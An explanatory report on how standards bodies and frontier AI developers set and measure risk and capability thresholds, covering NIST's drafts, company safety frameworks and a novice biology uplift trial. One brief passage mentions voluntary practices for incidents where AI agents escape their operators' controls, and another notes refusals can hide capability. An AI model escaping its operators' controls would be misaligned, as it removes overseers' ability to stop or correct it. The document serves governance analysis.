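Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance standard on AI risk, for developers of general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, members of the team call for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk. They want governments to make those standards mandatory and give regulators the power and resources to enforce them.

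The team presents its profile as a contribution to the standards. Researchers who don't sell a model are better placed than its developer to propose criteria for unacceptable risk, because they have less to gain from lenient ones. But the profile is voluntary, so developers can ignore its advice. Only a government can provide the other parts of the team's proposal.

### The first draft of NIST AI 800-1

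NIST AI 800-1 is NIST's most direct attempt to address tolerance for severe risks. These voluntary guidelines come from the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. They concern "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The guidelines cover deliberate misuse but not accidents.

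In the first draft, from July 2024, NIST told developers to identify the level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable for each threat profile. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, for what purpose and with which of its capabilities. For example, a developer might set one limit for amateurs who try to make a pathogen and another for criminals who attack a hospital's computers. The developer was to adjust or halt development if the risk of someone stealing the model was above its limit, and to widen access to the model only when the risk of misuse was within its tolerance.

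This is much more specific than MAP 1.5. A developer that followed the draft would have to state and document a limit for each serious threat, and a sentence about moderate risk would no longer be enough. However, the developer still set the limits itself and could revise them if, for example, it came to expect greater benefits from the model. The lenient and strict developers could both have followed the first draft without changing their decisions.

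### A dispute over fixed limits

The draft prompted a useful disagreement about whether a developer should decide on release by comparing a risk estimate with a fixed limit. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, argue against this in a comment with the same title as the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They support setting risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm, but they think risk estimates are too unreliable to determine a release decision.

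They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which a developer can test more reliably. In the pathogen example, the testing team would make its guesses about hostile groups and laboratory work in advance, then use those guesses to work out how much help from the model would make the overall risk too high. The release decision would depend on whether the model could give that much help. The developer could still consider its risk estimate alongside other evidence.

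This still requires guesses, but the developer makes them before it has a finished model and a launch date. Guesses made later are easy to adjust. If the strict developer wanted to release its model, it could halve each of the four inputs and reduce the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,600,000, which is within its limit. Each change would be small compared with the uncertainty, so a reviewer would find it hard to prove any of them wrong.

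The proposal doesn't settle who should choose the underlying risk threshold. If the lenient and strict developers both followed it, the lenient one would let its model give much more help before stopping. Schuett and colleagues suggest several ways to set risk thresholds, such as adapting limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, or surveying people. A survey would at least give the public some influence, though the developer would decide what to do with the answers.

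In *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, writes that developers should not be the only ones to set risk thresholds. The team says independent experts and the public should be able to criticise the thresholds, and ideally qualified third parties would set or approve them. It also wants the thresholds to be numerical, and gives the example of a promise not to deploy a model in a way that creates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths.

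A fixed limit isn't necessarily strict. MIRI's example limit applies to the whole deployment, so the strict developer could release the model with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and keep it in use for about a century before reaching the limit. A model right at the lenient developer's yearly limit would reach MIRI's limit in one year. MIRI offers the number only as an illustration, but the calculation shows that how strict a limit is depends heavily on details such as the period it covers.

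MIRI concedes that there aren't good methods for telling whether a model has crossed a probabilistic limit. It also worries that developers will use unprincipled arguments to claim that they are within the limit, as the strict developer could by halving its inputs. For the most severe risks, it therefore recommends an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Schuett and colleagues also recommend safety cases for the most capable models.

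Commenters broadly agreed that measurement was poor. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, praised the draft for its clarity about problems such as the uncertain link between a measured capability and actual harm. Commenters disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Schuett and colleagues would rely on capability tests because these are better than estimates of harm. MIRI doubts those tests too, since an easy test or a poor choice of prompts can make a model seem to lack an ability it has. It thinks uncertainty about a powerful model may itself be a reason not to release the model widely.

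Schuett and colleagues seem right that a risk estimate such as 1 in 100,000 shouldn't decide a release by itself, and MIRI seems right that the developer shouldn't be the only one to choose the acceptable level of risk. These positions are compatible, because an independent body could choose that level and experts could translate it into capabilities that a developer can test for.

### What NIST changed

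The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) did not adopt this combination. It removed the practice of identifying an unacceptable level of risk and used softer wording elsewhere.

| Decision | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Identify an unacceptable level of misuse risk and define a risk threshold for each threat profile | Consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" |
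| When to halt development | Adjust or halt it until the risk of theft is adequately managed and within the developer's thresholds | Adjust or halt it until the risk of unauthorised access is adequately managed |
| When to deploy | Widen access only when misuse risk is adequately managed and at least within the developer's tolerance | If the developer can't adequately manage the risk, determine whether to modify or delay deployment |

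In the second draft, NIST still suggests that developers document why they considered a risk adequately managed, including that it was within their tolerances. But NIST no longer recommends that they first set a limit for each threat. It also suggests that developers match safeguards to the capabilities they expect a model to have. This is closer to the approach that Schuett and colleagues favour, but NIST doesn't specify a capability level at which a developer must respond.

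NIST suggests that developers consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk they estimate and the risk they might face, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. A margin accounts for weak estimates and could make developers more cautious, but its effect depends on the risk limit. If the lenient developer multiplied its estimate by ten, the result would be 1 in 10,000, and it would still release the model.

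NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. It lists key updates, such as new appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse, but doesn't mention or explain the change to risk thresholds. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, records no later step and no final version. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news article updated in March 2026, describes the guidelines as still an active initiative as of August 2025.

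On 16 October 2026, NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. According to the National Law Review, the practices let a developer start or resume work once its leadership is satisfied with the risk.

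## What a capability threshold states

Developers of frontier models publish their own limits, but they usually define them by what a model can do, without stating how much harm they would accept. A complete limit of this kind has five parts: the harm the developer fears, the ability that would enable it, the level of that ability at which the developer must act, the safeguards needed at that level, and a rule for what the developer does if those safeguards are missing.

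### The five parts and the AI RMF

The High threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all five parts. The table matches each part to the AI RMF subcategories it would help fill.

| Part | OpenAI's High threshold | AI RMF subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe harm from a known biological or chemical threat | MAP 5.1, likelihood and magnitude of impacts |
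| Ability | Helping someone create the threat | MEASURE 1.1, metrics for the most significant risks |
| Level | "Meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 | MAP 1.5, risk tolerance (in part) |
| Safeguards | Measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and security controls during development | MANAGE 1.3, planned responses, and MANAGE 1.4, residual risk |
| Rule if they are missing | No deployment | MANAGE 1.1, whether to proceed |

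The level only partly satisfies MAP 1.5, because OpenAI would also have to document how much risk it had in mind when it chose that level.

A policy also has to say who decides whether a risk assessment is adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, which would help to fill GOVERN 2.3. Outside reviewers would help with MEASURE 1.3. With these two, a policy would help to fill eight of the 72 subcategories, so a developer with an excellent threshold for pathogens could still have done nothing about bias or privacy.

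OpenAI also has a higher level, called Critical. According to METR, a High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical model creates a new route with no ready precedent. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain its practices in terms of new laws, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

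Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. It sets the levels as if there were no safeguards, so a model can reach one and still be fit for release. METR counts the company among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

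Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force as version 3.4 since 8 July, lists harms, abilities and levels much as the others do, but it gives two sets of safeguards for each threshold. One is what Anthropic plans to do, and the other is what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to stop if the industry-wide safeguards are missing.

### How the three companies word their thresholds

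The next table covers three domains in which all three companies have published policies or tested models. The Google DeepMind wording comes from version 3.0 (September 2025). The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that version 3.1 merged the AI research and misalignment domains, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that version 3.1 also added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains.

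| Domain | Company and level | What the model can do | Numbers | Words left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None | "significantly", "serious potential" |
| | Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Only rough ones, in footnotes | "functionally substitute" |
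| | OpenAI, High | Help novices create a known threat | A baseline year, 2021 | "meaningful" |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without a person | None | "highly dangerous" |
| | Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm | None | "severe scale" |
| Cyber | Anthropic | No threshold | | |
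| | OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | None | "reasonably hardened" |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None | "many", "hardened" |
| | Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm | None | "sufficient", "severe scale" |
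| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all its research staff, or bring about "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | Cost within a factor of 5; double the rate of progress | "plausible", "substantially" |
| | OpenAI, High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | A baseline year, 2024 | "highly performant" |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of model much faster | One-fifth of the time needed in 2024 | "superhuman", "several months" |
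| | Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress compared with historical rates | None | "substantially" |
| | Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | None | "approximately comparable" cost |

Companies set numerical thresholds only for AI research, where developers already measure speed and cost. No company gives a number for how much help with a weapon is too much. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 16 out of 100 complete it with the model. One employee could call that significant help and another a small improvement, and Anthropic's wording wouldn't settle the disagreement.

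Anthropic's footnotes on novel weapons narrow the threshold's meaning somewhat. The weapon must be capable of harm at least comparable to COVID-19, the team might have millions of dollars, and the experts the model replaces might number in the hundreds worldwide. The footnotes describe the scenario well but don't specify how reliably the model must perform.

OpenAI compares each new model with the tools of 2021, which keeps its standard from slipping as other companies release more dangerous models. If it compared each model with whatever else was on the market, a dangerous model would count as adding very little risk once a rival had released an equally dangerous one. Anthropic likewise measures help with novel weapons against a world that has only the best models of 2023. Meta, by contrast, bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, in the wording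 that METR reproduces. Read literally, this might let a Meta model escape the threshold because another company's model was just as dangerous.

The companies also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's earlier thresholds included radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current ones do not. METR had listed cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2 of its policy. At OpenAI, cyber has recently caused the most concern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical abilities.

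### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more numerical than any of its others. A model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold can also be met through "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect gains in AI capabilities at double the normal rate.

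Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of using it each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate, since progress may also depend on things such as the supply of chips.

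The new rate must also be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its progress by hiring thousands of people wouldn't meet the threshold. It must also be plausible that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

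Even so, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The limit of 2 is well inside that interval. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

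On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that Anthropic didn't think the model had met it, though with some uncertainty. The statements are compatible because the threshold includes acceleration that Anthropic expects, and the company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. Applying the numerical threshold still required much judgement, but it gave Anthropic and METR a more definite question to disagree about than the word "significantly" would have.

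### Four kinds of limit applied to one model

A capability threshold is easy to confuse with a risk threshold, a compute threshold or a benchmark target. A risk threshold is a specified likelihood and severity of harm. A compute threshold is a specified amount of training computation, which a developer can calculate before testing the model. A benchmark target is a score that a developer wants to reach, usually because a better score means a better product.

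Suppose a developer trains a small biology model partly on a larger model's answers, which is a cheap way to pass on abilities. It plans to license the smaller model to 40 vaccine laboratories it has vetted. The limits in the table are invented for this example.

| Kind of limit | The limit | The model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Rules apply above 10²⁶ operations in training | 4 × 10²⁵ operations | The rules don't apply |
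| Capability threshold | Meaningful help to novices who try to make a known pathogen | It gives such help | Add safeguards before release |
| Risk threshold | A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of a disaster that kills over 1,000 people | An estimated 1 in 1,000,000, given the planned customers | Release as planned |
| Benchmark target | 90% on a test of laboratory planning | 84% | Keep training |

Each verdict follows from its limit. The compute threshold misses the model because training on a larger model's answers needs relatively little computation. The risk estimate is low because 40 vetted laboratories are unlikely to include anyone who wants to cause an epidemic. A score of 84% is disappointing for the product team.

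The safety team might find the same 84% alarming. A benchmark can serve as a target or as an indicator that a model has reached a capability threshold, depending on what the developer has decided to do in response to the score. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely much more on quantitative benchmarks in their safety policies than most developers do.

Suppose the developer decides to let anyone download the model. The computation, abilities and benchmark score stay the same, but the estimated risk might rise to 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the limit. The capability threshold already required safeguards, and a developer can't enforce most of them on copies that other people run. If the developer followed its own rule, it wouldn't publish the model.

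In practice the kinds of threshold overlap. Google DeepMind's level for chemical and biological weapons refers to additional expected harm, so it is partly a risk threshold. The company therefore has to estimate what people would do with the model before it can say whether the model has reached the level.

### Why use abilities as the limit?

The main argument for capability thresholds, which Schuett and colleagues made in their comment to NIST, is that a developer can test an ability more reliably than it can estimate a risk. The developer of the vaccine model can test whether it helps novices by having some of them use it, whereas the 1 in 1,000,000 figure depends on guesses about everyone who works in 40 laboratories.

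Models' abilities are getting harder to judge, though. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Observing an ability is still easier than estimating a risk, but by less than when models clearly failed the tests.

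Committing in advance can also change how a company works. Anthropic says its policy was a "forcing function", meaning that the public commitment made different parts of the company do safety work they might otherwise have put off.

Developers vary in how much they commit to in advance. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified beforehand with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and the threshold. Anthropic had sensible reasons, since a test chosen a year early may miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. But a company that chooses its tests later can more easily choose ones its model will pass.

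Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's conclusions. METR could disagree with Anthropic about the July models because Anthropic had published the threshold and let METR see internal data. Most readers can't repeat that check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company "redacted a lot" from METR's accompanying report and that this made the work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others speed up.

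The vaccine model illustrates the most common objection, which is that capability is not the same as risk. The same model is fairly safe if only 40 laboratories can use it and very dangerous if anyone on the internet can. Defenders can reply that a threshold obliges the developer to add safeguards rather than banning the model, and that these safeguards can depend on who the users are. A developer might accept vetting and monitoring for the laboratories and require much stronger filters for the public.

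This reply works only if the safeguards are demanding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company might judge that a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9% both "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The objection seems right, and it also applies to much of Anthropic's policy, since a "strong argument" for safety can be stronger or weaker.

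The more serious objection is that the company writes its own limit and can rewrite it. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. It clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research dramatically but overall progress stayed level because other factors were slowing it down. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. This is a plausible reading of the threshold's purpose, but Anthropic both wrote the clarification and benefited from it.

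Defenders reply that publication makes such changes visible. Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions, shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and about once a year commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the outcomes were safe, so it resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more than an independent assessment of the model. According to the commentary on Google DeepMind's version 3.1, that company also still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Publishing changes is much better than keeping them secret, but it doesn't give readers the power to restore a limit that has been loosened.

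### Anthropic's version 3.0 and the end of its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds. It could also deploy one that had passed a threshold, once it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need more. These conditions applied regardless of what other developers did.

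Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and later revisions have kept its structure. Anthropic stopped promising to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

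For some thresholds, there is little practical difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do. It expects to keep meeting its recommendations on non-novel chemical and biological weapons, although it doesn't guarantee this. The gap is much wider for automated AI research, where Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal a model. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models for dangerous behaviour, and find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside testers can. These measures are useful, but a company could take them all and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

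Two kinds of document partly replaced the old pledge. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal, which Anthropic set in February, was to match or beat its outside testers at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of its own reward programmes for testers.

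Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers its models, the threats and the safeguards together. It has to explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it concludes that AI developers as a group are creating a high level of risk and goes ahead partly because its own share is relatively small, it must say so and compare its safeguards with its competitors'. If that argument is a major part of the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. The old policy restricted Anthropic more, but the new one probably gives readers a better account of the overall danger.

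Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one developer's pause might make the world less safe. Suppose five developers sell similar models, and the one with the best safeguards accounts for a tenth of the total risk. If it pauses, the total falls by at most a tenth. If its customers then move to a developer with weak safeguards, the total could rise. Anthropic added that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, while the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

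One developer can reasonably argue that pausing alone would achieve little, but all five can make the same argument at once. Then nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer a general pause. A promise to stop regardless of rivals was one way to start breaking that deadlock, because other developers could see it and match it. It also protected Anthropic from its own commercial interests, since a company under pressure to release a model will find it easy to believe that its rivals are worse.

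Anthropic made some of its commitments depend on its competitors. It calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race with one careless rival, the case that originally worried Anthropic. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to do so.

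These conditions also require Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. The company writes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its judgement.

Critics have concentrated on the lost pledge. Semafor reported the change in February under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share prospectus in October and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would not slow development on its own, though it would admit embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic doesn't really dispute this. It argues that the best way to implement its recommendations is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei,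 proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold that defines a "highly capable" model. Versions of the policy define this threshold differently, so the old pledge might not have applied on the same day. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold without the required safeguards would have been a reason to stop, whatever anyone else was doing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or has strong evidence that they are all being careful.

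## Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

These rules take effect only once a developer decides that its model has reached a threshold, and no test can measure this directly. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, concerns what novices could do with a model, and the company has to judge this before the public has used it. A developer therefore relies on a test result, called an indicator, to argue that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold.

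### Three verdicts

In the earlier example, the developer's threshold is meaningful help to novices, and its indicator is the model's score on a 200-question test about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The developer rules the ability out if the evidence is good enough to conclude that the model can't give such help, and rules it in if the evidence is good enough to conclude that it can. Often the evidence fits both possibilities, so the developer can't rule the ability out.

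When a developer says "we cannot rule it out" about a model crossing a threshold, the evidence could support anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty that it has. People sometimes hear the phrase as a polite yes, and it may be meant that way, but a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say the same.

How a developer responds when it can't rule an ability out may matter more than which test it picks. Poor evidence makes the developer more cautious if it adds safeguards in that case, but lets it release sooner if it waits for confirmation that the model has the ability. A developer that waits therefore has a reason not to test very hard. Under the cautious rule, a university biologist may find that the model refuses ordinary questions because of an ability it turns out not to have, but that seems acceptable when the harm to be prevented is an epidemic.

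Developers also need to explain why an indicator result shows that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, and they don't always do so. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Keller, Steed and Bergman write that claims about what AI systems can do often don't match what the benchmark measured. They give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that is based on accuracy at answering maths problems.

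### Why an easy test can only rule out

A novice who wants to make a pathogen needs good answers to laboratory questions, but also equipment, manual skill and some way of noticing when the model is wrong. If the model gets only 30 questions right on a test of 200 laboratory questions, the developer can reasonably conclude that it wouldn't be much help. If the model gets 180 right, the developer has learned that one obstacle is gone, but nothing about the others.

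A realistic test is better at showing that a model helps than at showing that it doesn't. Suppose a developer gives novices eight weeks in a laboratory to make a harmless virus, using methods similar to those needed for a dangerous one. If most of those with the model succeed and most of those without it fail, that would be strong evidence that the model helps. If both groups fail, the model might not help, but it's also possible that eight weeks was too short or that the participants never learned to ask it good questions.

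| Test | If the result is low | If the result is high |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about laboratory work | Rules the ability out, provided the testers got the model's best answers | Can't rule it out |
| Novices plan the work on a computer | Some evidence against the ability | Can't rule it out, with more reason for concern |
| Novices do the work in a laboratory | Rules it out only for similar users, with similar time and models | Rules it in, or comes close |

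Developers have good reason to start with written questions, which are cheap and take only hours to run. But once models answer nearly all of them correctly, the questions can no longer show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and developers must either run an expensive trial or rely on expert judgement. This is one way that ruling out a threshold can become subjective, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6.

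### Getting a model's best performance

Even a low score on an easy test rules out an ability only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it think for longer, and retraining it so that it stops refusing.

Suppose a model refuses 100 of the 200 questions on a test and answers 60 of the others correctly. If the developer removes the refusals and the score rises to 150, the refusals had made the model look less capable than it is. An attacker who finds a way around the refusals, or steals the model and retrains it, gets the version that scores 150.

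The number of attempts also matters. If a model breaks into a test computer in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, so 89% is closer to the relevant figure. The 20% is more relevant for a laboratory procedure that takes a month and uses up scarce materials.

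*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to aim for an upper bound on what a model can do, putting as much effort into elicitation as likely attackers would. It also asks them to repeat the tests whenever training has used a certain amount of additional computing power, and at fixed intervals, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. This is sound advice, but it is hard to know how much elicitation is enough. A testing team with two weeks can't rule out that a criminal group with a year would do better, and the team's employer would usually prefer a lower score.

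### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether models help novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a standard laboratory tool that isn't known to cause disease. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use, and the inventory included irrelevant ones.

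The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

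The main question was how many people would complete the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Nine successes are far too few to prove that models don't help. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial would need at least 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

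The results look somewhat different for the smaller steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made novices somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful.

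Suppose a developer had set a numerical threshold, under which any model that doubles a novice's chance of success is too dangerous to release without safeguards. The developer could tell whether the models had crossed it only if the whole interval lay above or below 2. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so after eight weeks and 153 people the developer still couldn't rule out a doubling. If the threshold had been 3, the developer could have concluded from the same data that the models were below it, at least for users like these.

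A computer-based study from the same month would have led to a different verdict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%, with an estimated odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). One test of long written answers on virology was an exception, with similar scores in both groups. If the developer had used accuracy on the study's tasks as its indicator, with the same limit of 2, it would have had to conclude that the models were well over the limit. A developer's verdict can therefore depend on which of two reasonable-looking indicators it chooses.

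The laboratory trial deserves more weight as evidence of what novices could do in 2025, because it is closer to the harm. But the participants don't seem to have got the most out of the models. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, though asking about a photograph of a dish of cells is an obvious use. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice would have changed much. The models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

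Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, partly because models and users' skills keep changing. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. By November 2026, the companies had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and write up, so its results will nearly always apply to models that people have stopped using.

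The result also depends on the comparison group. The control group had no AI tools, so the trial measures uplift relative to something like the world before chatbots. That suits a threshold with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's. If the control group had used last year's models, the measured uplift would probably have been smaller. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

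### From uplift to expected harm

A developer that has a risk tolerance as well as a capability threshold needs to turn uplift into an estimate of harm. The simplest way is to multiply the number of attempts a year by each attempt's chance of success without a model, and then by the uplift.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, each with a 2% chance of success, and that the developer has set its tolerance at 0.3 expected successes a year. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average.

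| Uplift from the model | Expected successes a year | Compared with a tolerance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end of the interval) | 0.15 | Within it |
| 1 (no effect) | 0.20 | Within it |
| 1.4 (central estimate) | 0.28 | Just within it |
| 2.62 (high end) | 0.52 | Well above it |

The tolerance falls inside the range from 0.15 to 0.52, so the developer again can't rule out a breach. A developer that looked only at the central estimate would miss this and release the model.

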